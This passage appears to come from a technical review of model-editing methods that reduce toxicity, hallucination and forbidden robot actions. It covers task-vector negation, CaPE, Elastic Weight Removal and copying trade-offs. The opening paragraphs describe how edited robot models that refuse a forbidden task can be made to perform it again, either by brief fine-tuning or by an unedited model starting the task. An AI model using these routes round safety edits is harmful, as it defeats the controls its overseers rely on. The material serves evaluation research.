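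Negation probably hides a skill more than it erases it, both in robots and in the image classifiers that confidently mislabelled digits. The edited robot failed at the middle-drawer task even when the researchers reworded the instruction in three ways. But after 250 steps of fine-tuning it succeeded 85% of the time, while the starting model, which had never learned the task, was still at 0%. This result comes from one skill and one training run.

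The audit also began every attempt at the start of a task. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead let an unedited model begin a forbidden task and then handed control to an edited one. Some edited models never turned on the stove when they started the task themselves, but did so every time they took over halfway. The idea came from language models, which can continue a harmful answer if someone supplies its opening words. The paper did not test negation, but the same handover test would be easy to run on a detoxified text model.

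They also found that some robots left the forbidden task unfinished by dropping the bottle they were holding. If only completed tasks are counted, this looks like a success, just as harmless nonsense gets a good toxicity score. To address this, they trained the model to hold still during the forbidden task while it kept practising the others. After a handover, it completed forbidden tasks only 1.3% of the time and dropped nothing. On the basket tasks, this method kept the other skills at 93%. Negation had left them at 6%, but in a different robot model, MergeVLA.

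## Reducing invented facts in news summaries

A program that summarises news should report only what the article supports, but many such programs learned from summaries that contain unsupported details. XSUM, a widely used training collection, pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence reference summaries, each taken from the journalist's introduction to the article. An introduction often contains a full name, an age or a figure that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked three annotators to check 500 of these pairs and found that 76.9% of the reference summaries contained something the article did not support.

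Training makes the words of the reference more probable, whether or not the article supports them. If most introductions give a name and an age, the model learns to supply both. One article reported the death of an Irish actor but called him only Lally and didn't give his age. A model trained on XSUM wrote that "Daithi Lally" had died "at the age of 60". The details that journalists added were presumably true, but Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of those that models added were wrong.

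### What it costs to discard the noisy examples

The obvious remedy is to train only on clean examples. Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues tried this with BART in *CaPE* (2023, first posted in 2021). They kept only the XSUM examples in which every named entity in the summary, such as a person, place or organisation, also appears in the article. This left 50,270 examples, about a quarter of the training set.

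The model trained on filtered data had lower ROUGE scores, which measure overlap with the reference summary, than a model trained on all the data. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, was 9% lower, and ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, was 18% lower, at 18.39 instead of 22.53. Entity recall, the share of entities in the reference that also appear in the generated summary, was 21% lower, at 42.58% instead of 53.69%.

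Some of this damage is real, because the model has less to learn from, and the problem is worse for small languages. In *mFACE* (2022), filtering left only 557 of 1,313 training examples in Scottish Gaelic. But a model that stops guessing names also loses credit for its correct guesses. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021) examined the entities that a model trained on noisy XSUM examples had added to its summaries. About half (50.5%) of those that a classifier judged to be true also appeared in the reference.

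*Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) found that filtering did little harm to ROUGE on test articles that contain every entity in their reference summary. That paper used a different summariser, but its result suggests that much of the 21% drop comes from names that appear in the reference summary but not in the article.

### An expert and an anti-expert from the same summariser

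CaPE (contrastive parameter ensembling) uses the noisy examples instead of discarding them. It starts with a BART summariser already trained on the full dataset, then fine-tunes one copy on clean examples and another on noisy ones.

Two automatic metrics select the examples. Entity precision is the percentage of entity words in the summary that also appear in the article. It catches an invented name, but if the article reports that Smith beat Jones and the summary reports that Jones beat Smith, entity precision is still 100%. Dependency arc entailment (DAE) can catch this error. It splits the summary into grammatical links between words, such as a verb and its subject, and checks whether the article supports each link. For XSUM, the selection was:

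| Metric | Clean examples, for the expert | Noisy examples, for the anti-expert |
|---|---|---|
| Entity precision | 100% (50,270 examples) | 10% or less (26,208) |
| DAE errors | none (39,009) | 15 or more (7,962) |

If θ is the list of the base summariser's weights, θ⁺ the expert's and θ⁻ the anti-expert's, the edited weights are

θ_new = θ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

This is the DExperts formula with weights in place of logits, so any change common to both copies, perhaps from further training on news, cancels out. As with negation, the edited model runs as fast as the original. Training the two extra models added at most 14% to the training time.

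Training the expert and anti-expert from the finished summariser works better overall than training them from plain BART. When Choubey and colleagues started from plain BART, entity precision improved about as much, but ROUGE, entity recall and the DAE scores were worse.

### Results on XSUM and CNN/DM

They tried α in steps of 0.2 and chose a value that lowered ROUGE-1 and entity recall by no more than 1% on validation data. The best compromise on XSUM combined the DAE expert with the entity-precision anti-expert at α = 0.4. The table also includes the DAE expert alone and three methods that correct the base model's summaries afterwards.

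| Method | Summaries without a DAE error | Entity precision | Entity recall | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base summariser | 34.75% | 63.82% | 53.66% | 45.34 | 22.21 |
| CaPE, α = 0.4 | 40.55% | 68.24% | 53.91% | 45.14 | 21.97 |
| CaPE, α = 1.0 | 48.78% | 74.30% | 52.34% | 43.56 | 20.39 |
| DAE expert alone | 41.35% | 67.73% | 53.04% | 44.79 | not reported |
| Refill entities | 33.67% | 62.36% | 53.93% | 45.34 | 22.30 |
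| Refill entities, clean training data | 40.09% | 72.98% | 45.72% | 43.82 | 20.40 |
| Swap entities and rerank | 35.99% | 66.06% | 52.23% | 45.03 | 21.87 |

At α = 0.4, the share of summaries without a DAE error rose by 5.8 percentage points from 34.75%, while the ROUGE scores and entity recall barely changed. The paper's headline improvement of 16.69% is the relative gain. Most summaries still contained at least one error. At α = 1.0, nearly half were free of errors, but ROUGE-2 fell by 8%.

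CNN/DM consists of articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, with summaries that are longer and stay closer to the source text. The base model already scored 75.0%, and the best CaPE variant, which used DAE to choose the examples for both models, scored 86.5%. ROUGE-2 fell from 21.07 to 20.79.

Of the correction methods, only refilling the entities with a model trained on clean references came close to CaPE on XSUM, but it lost 15% of entity recall. CaPE at α = 1.0 had nearly the same ROUGE-2, more summaries without a DAE error and much higher entity recall. Correcting summaries afterwards also needs a second model and doubles the time per summary. On CNN/DM, none of the three correction methods raised the share of summaries without a DAE error above the base model's.

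Human annotators saw a smaller difference when they compared CaPE's summaries with the base model's for 100 articles from each collection. On XSUM, they judged CaPE's summary more consistent with the article in 19 cases, less consistent in 14 and no different in 67. This result fits a true improvement of about 5 points, but it also fits no improvement, because a split at least as uneven as 19 to 14 would occur about half the time if CaPE made no difference on average. On CNN/DM, they judged CaPE's summary more consistent in 6 cases, less consistent in 2 and no different in 92, which could also be due to chance.

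### Does the anti-expert help?

Choubey and colleagues also tested edits that used only the expert, θ + α(θ⁺ − θ), or only the anti-expert, θ + α(θ − θ⁻), with examples chosen by entity precision. Both edits improved the faithfulness scores. Combining the expert and anti-expert improved these scores faster as α increased, while ROUGE-1 and entity recall stayed between those of the two single-model edits.

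CaPE's faster improvement is weak evidence for combining the two simpler edits, because the CaPE edit is exactly their sum and so applies both at the same α. A fairer comparison would hold ROUGE or faithfulness equal. The closest available is between CaPE at α = 0.4 and the DAE expert, which have almost the same faithfulness scores. The expert is the base summariser after one more pass through 39,009 clean examples. It lost 1.2% of both ROUGE-1 and entity recall, while CaPE lost 0.4% of ROUGE-1 and no entity recall. At this setting, the anti-expert seems to help more by preserving content than by removing errors. Its larger contribution may come at α = 1.0, where CaPE goes well beyond what the expert achieved.

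The DAE anti-expert may have learned to write long summaries as well as to invent facts. A summary needs at least 15 grammatical links to contain 15 errors, so this rule selects long summaries. The resulting model recalled more of the reference's entities than the base model (57.4% against 53.7%), as a wordier model would. Subtracting it could therefore make summaries shorter, which leaves fewer places for errors. The CNN/DM result of 86.5% used this kind of anti-expert.

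### Testing with the metrics that chose the data

The strongest results were on entity precision and DAE, the same metrics used to select the training examples. A model trained this way could learn whatever the two metrics reward, including their mistakes. Selecting examples by entity precision alone still raised the share of summaries without a DAE error to 39.1%, so the gains did carry over from one metric to the other. But the two metrics are hardly independent, because an invented name usually lowers both scores.

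Choubey and colleagues therefore added metrics that had played no part in the selection. An entailment score measures how strongly sentences in the article imply the summary. QAFactEval generates questions from the summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers. On XSUM:

| Metric | Base summariser | Refill entities, clean training data | CaPE, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries without a DAE error | 34.75% | 40.09% | 40.55% |
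| Entity precision | 63.82% | 72.98% | 68.24% |
| Entailment score | 22.70 | 22.30 | 23.10 |
| QAFactEval | 2.104 | 2.098 | 2.205 |

The selection metrics can be misleading. The refilling method, whose training data was also filtered by entity precision, did well on both of them but scored slightly below the base summariser on the two independent metrics. CaPE improved on all four, so it learned more than how to score well on the metrics used to select its data. But its gains on the independent metrics were small, at 0.4 points for entailment and 4.8% for QAFactEval. On CNN/DM, entailment rose from 84.2 to 86.8 and QAFactEval by 1.1%.

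A metric can be independent of the training data and still have the same flaws. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested six metrics on summaries that people had corrected. Scores on QuestEval, which CaPE also improved, did not rise meaningfully after the corrections. For four of the others, including one based on entailment, adding an empty phrase such as "the document discusses" raised scores by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the facts.

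Copying is a more likely source of inflated scores in CaPE. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, grouped training examples by how many of the summary's words came from the source, then trained a BART model on each group without trying to improve faithfulness. On a headline-writing task, human judges rated the output of the model trained on the summaries that copied least 71.8% faithful, compared with 89.2% for the model trained on those that copied most.

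These control models make it possible to compare other methods at the same level of copying. Loss truncation, which ignores training examples that the model finds unusually hard to predict, raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%, but it also raised the share of words taken from the source from 76.1% to 79.6%. Linear interpolation between the two nearest control models gives about 87.8% faithfulness for that amount of copying, so loss truncation was no more faithful than the control models.

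Choubey and colleagues report no such control. Their rules for choosing clean examples probably favour summaries that reuse the article's wording, so the expert may have learned to copy more. XSUM's one-sentence summaries limit how much a model can gain by copying whole sentences, but the model can still copy names and phrases.

### When the reference is wrong too

ROUGE and entity recall limited how far CaPE could adjust the model, although both measure agreement with reference summaries, which often contain details the article doesn't support. Suppose an article reports the death of an actor it calls only Jones, and the reference is "Actor Mary Jones has died aged 60". The faithful summary "Actor Jones has died" has three pairs of adjacent words and shares two of them with the reference, which has six, so its ROUGE-2 score is 44%. "Actor Anna Jones has died aged 64" shares three of its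 six pairs and scores 50%, even though the first name and age are wrong.

Maynez and colleagues found that ROUGE-2 had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with human judgements of faithfulness, compared with 0.43 for an entailment score. When they used entailment to choose among summaries from four systems, the share that people judged faithful rose from 26.9% for the best single system to 31.5%, while ROUGE-2 fell from 16.96 to 14.02. Three of the four systems had much lower ROUGE than the best one, which explains part of that fall.

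The drop in ROUGE-2 at α = 1.0 could therefore mean that CaPE removed invented details, useful content or both. In one example, about fraud at a charity, it removed both. The base summariser had invented a sum of £1 million, and CaPE removed it along with the correct statement that someone had uncovered the fraud. In the summary about the actor, CaPE replaced the invented age with his role in a soap opera, but also changed "Daithi" to "Seamus", which the article does not support either.

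In another example, the base summariser wrote that Russia was marking the tenth anniversary of the sinking of the submarine *Kursk*. Choubey and colleagues count "10th" as a factual error because the article does not mention it. But it was probably correct, since the submarine sank in August 2000 and the article describes a Thursday ceremony held while Vladimir Putin was not president, which fits August 2010. At α = 0.8, CaPE removed the anniversary and described a minute's silence instead, which made the summary more faithful to the article but no more factual.

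### Summarisers that no longer learn from these references

Newer language models can summarise without training on XSUM, and people often prefer their summaries to the references, but these models still invent details. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to check summaries of XSUM articles and found unsupported passages in 70% of Llama-3.2-1B's summaries and 25% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Noisy references therefore cannot fully explain invented facts, although they remain a good explanation for the behaviour of models trained to imitate them.

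Huang and colleagues used such model-written summaries as training data and tested the edit

θ_new = θ + (1 − ε)τ⁺ − ετ⁻

where τ⁺ and τ⁻ are task vectors from faithful and unfaithful summaries. At ε = 0.5, this is the CaPE formula with α = 0.5. They mainly used ε = 0.3, which gives the expert more weight. The alternative, unlikelihood training, directly lowers the probability of the unsupported words. Unlike gradient ascent, it has little left to gain once a word is already improbable. GPT-4o rated the resulting summaries of chat conversations for consistency:

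| Model | Trained on faithful summaries only | Task vectors | Unlikelihood training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.035 | 4.010 | 4.166 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4.170 | 4.231 | 4.342 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4.528 | 4.733 | 4.675 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.581 | 4.760 | 4.749 |

Task vectors worked best on the two larger models, but for most models too large an ε made the summaries worse. The baseline is an expert alone, so these results are better evidence for the value of an anti-expert than the original CaPE ablation. The evaluation is circular in the same way, though, because GPT-4o both labelled the training data and graded the output. AlignScore, a separate metric, also rose for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.906 to 0.935 on XSUM, but it is one of the metrics that Ramprasad and Wallace could inflate with an empty phrase.

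Other recent methods check the summary while the model writes it. *PrefixNLI* (2025) estimates the probability p that the article supports the summary so far plus each candidate token, then adds λ log(p / (1 − p)) to that token's logit. The logit stays the same when p is 0.5 and falls by about 2.2λ when p is 0.1. This method needs a trained checker to estimate p, instead of an expert and an anti-expert.

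*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) raises the logits of tokens that the source supports. On XSUM with Mistral-7B, one version scored 56.0 on FactKB, an automatic factuality metric, compared with 39.2 for a method that contrasts the model's logits with and without the article. Its ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words match XSUM's reference summaries in the same order, was lower (14.6 against 16.6). As with CaPE at high strength, the lower score could reflect either lost content or fewer invented details.

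## Dialogue tied to documents: more faithful, more copied

A summary only has to report its source, but a reply in a conversation also has to respond to the other person. Copying a sentence from the source therefore works less well in dialogue, even though it is just as faithful. In *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023) give the example of a question about the comic-book hero the Flash, with a document that dates his first appearance to October 1956. A reply that gives November 1956 is unfaithful. Repeating the document's sentence and giving the correct date in new words are both faithful, but new words suit a conversation better.

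One study ran DExperts, plain negation, CaPE (which adds an expert's weights and subtracts an anti-expert's) and its own method on the same models, so logit and weight subtraction can be compared on faithfulness. The base models were two sizes of Google's Flan-T5, with 250 and 780 million parameters, fine-tuned on conversations. Every model received the right document for each reply, so the experiments leave out the errors that a search step would add.

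### Training a model to ignore its document

A hallucination anti-expert needs examples of unsupported replies. Daheim and colleagues made them by keeping each reply and replacing its document with one from a randomly chosen conversation. The reply about the Flash and October 1956 might be paired with a passage about beagles. Fine-tuning on this pair makes the reply more probable even though the passage doesn't support it, so the model learns to state details regardless of what the document contains.

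The base model had already trained on the same replies with their correct documents. A toxic anti-expert learns slang and quarrelsome topics along with abuse, but here the wording and topics are the same in both training runs. The runs differ mainly in the connection between reply and document, which is what the subtraction should target. The method seems less suited to small distortions, such as getting the month wrong when using the right passage, because this is a different mistake from ignoring the passage.

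Replacing the documents worked about as well as using human labels. The FaithDial project had already labeled replies in Wizard-of-Wikipedia, a collection of conversations based on Wikipedia passages. The annotators marked a reply as hallucinated if its content did not follow from the passage alone. This included personal opinions, so "I love the Flash too!" would count. An anti-expert trained on such replies learns friendly remarks as well as invented facts, so subtracting it could make the conversation less friendly.

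### A separate strength for each weight

Plain negation multiplies the whole task vector by one number, although some weights probably contribute much more to hallucination than others. Elastic Weight Removal (EWR) tries to find out which ones with Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive a model's output is to each weight. For a weight θ and N training replies, the estimate is

f = (1/N) Σₙ (∂ log p(replyₙ) / ∂θ)²

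The derivative is the change in a reply's log probability per unit change in the weight. If it is 3, −1 and 2 for three replies, f is (9 + 1 + 4)/3, or about 4.7. Squaring keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling. If the derivatives are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1, f is 0.02. Moving a weight by a small amount δ changes the model's output probabilities by about ½fδ², so the same movement has over 200 times as much effect in the first case. EWR uses only the values for single weights. The full Fisher information also has a value for every pair of weights, which would mean about 60 quadrillion numbers for the smaller Flan-T5.

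Let f be the value for the base model on ordinary conversations and f⁻ the value for the task vector τ on hallucinated ones. The edited weight is

θ_new = (λ₀fθ − λ₁f⁻τ) / (λ₀f + λ₁f⁻)

where λ₀ and λ₁ set the overall influence of the two models. Daheim and colleagues describe f and f⁻ as competing over each weight. If the weight matters mostly to ordinary conversation it should stay as it is, and if it matters mostly to hallucination it should change.

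The formula does something else as well. If w is the anti-expert's share of the denominator, λ₁f⁻ / (λ₀f + λ₁f⁻), it becomes

θ_new = (1 − w)θ − wτ

Plain negation with strength w would give θ − wτ. EWR also shrinks the base weight by the factor 1 − w. Suppose that a weight is 0.5 in the base model and 0.6 in the anti-expert, so that τ is 0.1, and that λ₀ and λ₁ are both 1:

| f : f⁻ | w | Negation with strength w | EWR | EWR with a minus sign in the denominator |
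|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 : 1 | 0.01 | 0.499 | 0.494 | 0.504 |
| 9 : 1 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | undefined |
| 1 : 9 | 0.9 | 0.41 | −0.04 | 0.05 |

In the second row, EWR lowers the weight by 0.06, of which 0.05 is shrinkage. A weight of 0.5 that didn't change during anti-expert training would still fall to 0.45. As f⁻ comes to dominate, w approaches 1 and the result approaches −τ, which is −0.1 here. In that limit, the edit erases what the base model stored in the weight, including anything unrelated to hallucination. Dividing by λ₀f alone would avoid the shrinkage, but the edit would become very large wherever f is close to zero.

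The last column is there because the paper contains two versions of the formula. The general version subtracts a behaviour by giving it a negative λ, and it uses the same λ in the denominator, which turns the plus sign there into a minus. With the minus sign, the weight in the example moves towards the anti-expert in the first two rows. The formula also divides by zero when the two terms are equal, and when f⁻ dominates, it leaves +τ, the change the method is meant to remove. The paper's pseudocode and worked special case both have the plus sign, so the plus sign is almost certainly intended.

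Another problem with f⁻ is that the method computes it by treating the task vector as a complete model, whose weights are the small differences between the anti-expert and the base model. Daheim and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may not be able to write meaningful text. It is therefore unclear whether its sensitive weights are the ones that cause hallucination in the real model.

The lead author returned to this in a second paper. Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching*, call the earlier choice odd and say that it lacks theoretical justification. They begin with the model that training without the unwanted data would have produced, calculate how far plain negation misses it, and correct for the error. For a single weight, their formula is

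θ_new = θ − α × (h + h⁻)/h_rest × τ

Here h is the strength of a penalty that keeps the weight near its base value while the anti-expert trains. The other two values measure how sharply the training error curves as the weight changes, h⁻ on the hallucinated examples and h_rest on the rest of the data. In practice, Fisher information stands in for these quantities, and h⁻ comes from the anti-expert rather than the task vector. The new formula doesn't shrink anything, so a weight that the anti-expert didn't change keeps its value.

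### Subtracting logits or weights

The hallucination score is the percentage of replies that an automatic classifier flags as unsupported. A second test, Q², is a question-answering check like QAFactEval. Word overlap compares the reply's words with the document's. The copying score, called density, is the sum of the squared lengths of all copied spans, divided by the length of the reply. In a 20-word reply, one copied span of 16 words gives a density of 12.8, while four separate spans of four words give 3.2.

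For the smaller Flan-T5 on Wizard-of-Wikipedia, the results were:

| Method | Hallucination score | Q² | Word overlap with document | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.3 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 12.4 |
| DExperts | 14.8 | 79.6 | 82.2 | 14.3 |
| CaPE | 13.2 | 78.2 | 75.9 | 11.2 |
| Plain negation | 19.4 | 75.9 | 74.4 | 11.1 |
| EWR | 18.1 | 78.0 | 80.8 | 13.5 |

Even the base model copied heavily. DExperts reduced the hallucination score about twice as much as plain negation did, but it also used an expert trained on replies that another model had judged to follow from their documents. CaPE is the fairer comparison because it used the same expert and anti-expert and differed only in combining weights instead of logits. It had a slightly lower hallucination score than DExperts and copied less. With the larger Flan-T5, its advantage grew, with 13.0 for CaPE against 17.9 for DExperts.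 DExperts did slightly better on Q² with both models. Daheim and colleagues also write the DExperts formula with a fixed strength of 1, so tuning the strength might have closed the gap.

Plain negation reduced both hallucination and copying but did not improve Q². The classifier behind the hallucination score comes from the FaithDial project, which also supplied the labels for the anti-expert. An edit that mainly removed opinions could therefore lower the hallucination score without making the remaining facts more accurate. The same kind of circularity affected CaPE's summaries.

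EWR improved the hallucination score by 6.2 points and Q² by 1.8, but it copied more. Its advantage over plain negation did not hold for the larger model, where the hallucination scores were 16.9 for EWR and 16.7 for negation. EWR also copied more there, with a density of 14.9 compared with 12.6. On Wizard-of-Wikipedia, the separate strengths seem to have done little besides increase overlap with the document.

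The second paper suggests that the anti-expert's training matters more than the weighting. For the same collection and the smaller model, Daheim and colleagues report that plain negation lowered the hallucination score from 27.5 to 13.8, a reduction of half instead of a fifth. They had trained the anti-expert with the penalty for moving away from the base model and subtracted the task vector at full strength. Their corrected formula lowered the score to 12.8. The correction helped more with the larger model, where plain negation lowered the score from 31.5 to 11.8 and the corrected formula lowered it to 8.8. That comparison has no copying score, so more copying could again explain part of the improvement.

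They also applied the corrected formula to toxicity in GPT-2 Small, where its main benefit was a smaller rise in perplexity. Plain negation reduced toxic outputs from 15.4% to 13.1% and raised corpus perplexity from 24.9 to 30.3. With the correction, toxic outputs fell to 12.8% and perplexity rose only to 26.9.

### Customer service and other collections

DSTC9 consists of conversations with a booking assistant that has to answer some questions from short FAQ entries. The same methods came out in a different order:

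| Method | Hallucination score | Q² | Word overlap with document | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.2 | 62.3 | 45.2 | 1.73 |
| DExperts | 2.9 | 74.9 | 55.7 | 2.83 |
| CaPE | 2.3 | 72.5 | 52.6 | 2.63 |
| Plain negation | 2.5 | 79.6 | 53.9 | 2.80 |
| EWR | 4.3 | 78.4 | 55.6 | 3.22 |

Plain negation now beat EWR on both faithfulness measures and copied less. It also did better than DExperts, though it used no expert. The expert may have been less useful here because dividing the training data left it with few examples. CaPE, which used the same expert, produced replies less similar to the human ones.

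Every method increased copying, but from a very low level. A density of 1.73 corresponds to one copied span of about six words in a 20-word reply, and 3.22 to a span of eight. The base model's overlap and Q² scores were so low that it probably often failed to use the FAQ entry at all, so some of the extra copying may be the information the customer had asked for. EWR's replies even became more similar to the human ones, with BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, rising from 18.5 to 20.0.

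EWR's best result came from DSTC11, a related dataset where the assistant must also draw on several customer reviews. The hallucination score fell from 76.6 to 60.0 with plain negation and to 41.1 with EWR, while EWR's word overlap rose only from 37.1 to 38.6. The improvement is too large for the small increase in copying to explain, although about two in five replies still failed the test.

Cleaner training data could make much of this unnecessary. Earlier research that Daheim and colleagues cite found hallucination in over 60% of three common dialogue collections, so these models, like the summarisers trained on XSUM, were partly imitating their examples. FaithDial includes Wizard-of-Wikipedia replies that people corrected. A base model trained and tested on FaithDial had a hallucination score of only 0.3 before any subtraction. Its word overlap with the document was 73.7, lower than the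 78.6 on the original collection, so the low hallucination score did not come from using more of the document's words. Its Q² score was worse, at 66.4 compared with 76.2 on the original, and plain negation lowered it further to 57.5, while EWR left it unchanged.

### What control tokens contributed

Human raters gave the highest faithfulness ratings to a combination of EWR and control tokens, which are labels in the model's input that describe the reply it should write. The control-token method, CTRL, dates from 2019. In training, one label recorded whether a separate model classified the reply as supported by the document, and another recorded whether the reply shared few, some or many words with it. To generate new replies, Daheim and colleagues set the labels to "supported" and "many words in common", so they had asked for some of the copying.

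Quark has the model write replies after each round of training, grades them, and continues training with the grades as labels. On Wizard-of-Wikipedia, it copied more than any other method tested, with a density of 18.6.

Three graduate students rated each of 218 examples. They judged whether everything in a reply was attributable to the document, how well the reply cooperated with the conversation (from 1 to 3), and whether it paraphrased the document (2) or largely copied it (1). A paraphrasing score of 1.19 thus means that 19% of the ratings were for paraphrasing. The ratings for Wizard-of-Wikipedia were:

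| Method | Attributable | Cooperativeness | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72.3% | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| Control tokens | 85.5% | 1.58 | 1.12 |
| Control tokens and plain negation | 88.8% | 1.58 | 1.16 |
| Control tokens and EWR | 96.8% | 1.50 | 1.08 |
| Quark | 93.1% | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| EWR with a rephrasing expert | 75.1% | 1.62 | 1.25 |

Attributability rose 24.5 points from the base model to the combination of control tokens and EWR. Control tokens alone account for 13.2 of those points and EWR's subtraction for the other 11.3. The tokens also account for about two thirds of the losses in both cooperativeness and paraphrasing. These shares might be different if EWR were applied first, but the students did not rate EWR on its own. They didn't rate DExperts either.

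Measured by density, the subtraction accounts for a larger share of the copying. Density rose from 12.4 to 13.9 with control tokens and then to 16.3 with EWR. This is compatible with the students' ratings because they could only label a reply as paraphrased or copied, so copying a longer span couldn't lower the rating of a reply that already counted as copied.

Adding plain negation to the control tokens raised attributability by only 3.3 points, but cooperativeness stayed the same and paraphrasing recovered slightly. This might be the better compromise for a chatbot that people are meant to enjoy talking to.

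On DSTC9, where the base model's attributability was already 89.7%, control tokens raised it to 94.7% and EWR raised it to 98.0%. Cooperativeness fell from 2.83 to 2.72 with the tokens and to 2.50 with EWR, so the subtraction caused most of the loss here. The top rating required a follow-up question, which a document rarely supports. An anti-expert trained to write text unrelated to its document may well have learned to ask such questions too. Quark was the most cooperative system on DSTC9, at 2.89, but also the least attributable, at 86.0%.

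### Adding an expert that rephrases

To reduce the copying, Daheim and colleagues trained an expert on replies that rephrase their documents. They took the lowest-density third of the training replies and kept only those that shared many single words with the document, since the rest were more likely to be hallucinated. The replies they kept use the document's vocabulary in short pieces. The EWR formula adds the expert's task vector, weighted by the expert's Fisher values.

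The strength of the edit controls the balance between faithfulness and copying. On Wizard-of-Wikipedia, the edited model both hallucinated less and copied less than the base model over a range of strengths. The human ratings are less impressive. Paraphrasing rose from 1.19 to 1.25, but attributability rose only from 72.3% to 75.1%, a gain that was not statistically significant, and cooperativeness fell to 1.62.

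On DSTC9, the expert did not prevent copying. Attributability reached 94.7%, but paraphrasing dropped from 1.71 to 1.49 and cooperativeness dropped to 2.41, the lowest of all the systems rated. The selection rule probably failed because a reply can have a low density without rephrasing anything. If an assistant copies half a sentence from the FAQ and then asks a long question, the question lowers the average. The requirement for shared words may have reduced cooperativeness, since it favours replies without such questions.

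### The same trade-off in newer models

Larger chat models need no separate anti-expert model for a logit contrast of this kind. Context-aware decoding runs one model with and without the document, and uses the run without it as the anti-expert. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and Lin, 2025) tested it on FaithDial conversations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of replies that a judge model rated faithful rose from 92.2% to 93.3%. The variety of the wording fell from 34.4 to 29.7, and a score for using the document without copying long passages fell from 34.2 to 23.8. With Qwen2.5-14B, the side effects were milder, but faithfulness did not improve.

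Their alternative, CoDe, reverses the subtraction. It computes

αz_doc + (1 − α)z_none

from the logits with and without the document. Context-aware decoding amounts to choosing α above 1, which makes the second coefficient negative. CoDe keeps α between 0 and 1, so that the model's ordinary conversational style contributes to the reply, and relies more on the document when the two versions disagree. It then favours candidate tokens that are closely related to words in the document.

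The second step produces the gain in faithfulness. With Llama 2 7B, blending alone lowered the share of faithful replies from 86.9% to 85.5%, while the complete method raised it to 90.8%. The second step also cancelled the reduction in copying from blending: the score for non-copied use ended at 29.9, compared with 30.0 for the ordinary model. CoDe made the replies more faithful but no more original, which is still a better result than context-aware decoding achieved.

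Other researchers accept the copying or aim for it. For legal text, *CoCoLex* (2025) blends a model's predictions with a distribution that copies from the retrieved documents, in proportions that depend on the model's confidence. *BLooP* (2026) promotes word pairs from the source during summarisation and describes the extra copying as modest. For CNN/DM articles, though, the share of the reference summaries' new words that Llama also produced fell from 4.0% to 2.0%. Human judges found the summaries no less readable.

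In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that copying is desirable in fields such as medicine, because the copied words are evidence of where a claim comes from. They found that, among six models answering the same 839 questions, those that copied more also hallucinated less. They then trained models to prefer answers that copy heavily. On a test whose documents contradict established facts, their version of Llama-3-8B followed the document 92.8% of the time after training on 365 examples. The strongest rival was trained on 18,000 examples and reached 80.2%.

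This shows that a small amount of training can make a model follow its document very closely, even when the document is wrong. It is harder to tell how much of this is due to copying, because Long and colleagues also filtered the preferred answers for faithfulness and added the correct conclusion to the best of them, so the model learned more than a habit of quoting. Strict copying also made the answers less fluent. When Mistral-7B could only select and reorder sentences from the document, output perplexity averaged 47.3, compared with 21.0 when it revised a freer answer until enough of it was copied. The two kinds of answer were about equally faithful.

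An October 2026 paper explains why copying so often accompanies faithfulness. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, divide an answer's sentences into those the model copied and those it wrote itself. If ρ is the copied share, and s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that the source supports, the faithfulness of the whole answer is

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

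Suppose the source supports 95% of the copied sentences and 80% of the others. Increasing the copied share from 40% to 70% then raises faithfulness from 86% to 90.5%, even though the sentences the model writes itself are no more reliable than before. Qwen3.5-9B showed such a gap on one set of questions, where the sentences it wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied.

In the Flan-T5 results, EWR's improvement on Wizard-of-Wikipedia is hard to interpret because copying increased at the same time. CaPE's improvement is more convincing because it came with less copying and a slightly better Q².

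Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B by rewarding it for the share of its sentences that the source supported. The copied share of its text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. Penalising copying didn't solve the problem, because the model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. The successful reward counted only sentences that the model had written itself, that the source supported, and that added something to the question. Across four models and five collections of questions, this lowered the error rate of self-written sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%.

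Human annotators confirmed a smaller improvement for Llama-3.1-8B, whose share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. The method counts a sentence as copied only if at least half of its words fall in exact matches of at least five words, so a close paraphrase still receives the reward. The method also made the models decline less often when the source did not contain the answer.

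## Anti-experts trained to state falsehoods

A chatbot that answers without a document relies on what it learned in training, and it may invent what it doesn't know. More training on true answers can make this worse. In *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, first posted in December 2023, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 3,500 accurate biographies. They then asked it for biographies of 500 people and had ChatGPT check every claim against Wikipedia. The share of correct claims fell from 63.8% before fine-tuning to 28.7% after.

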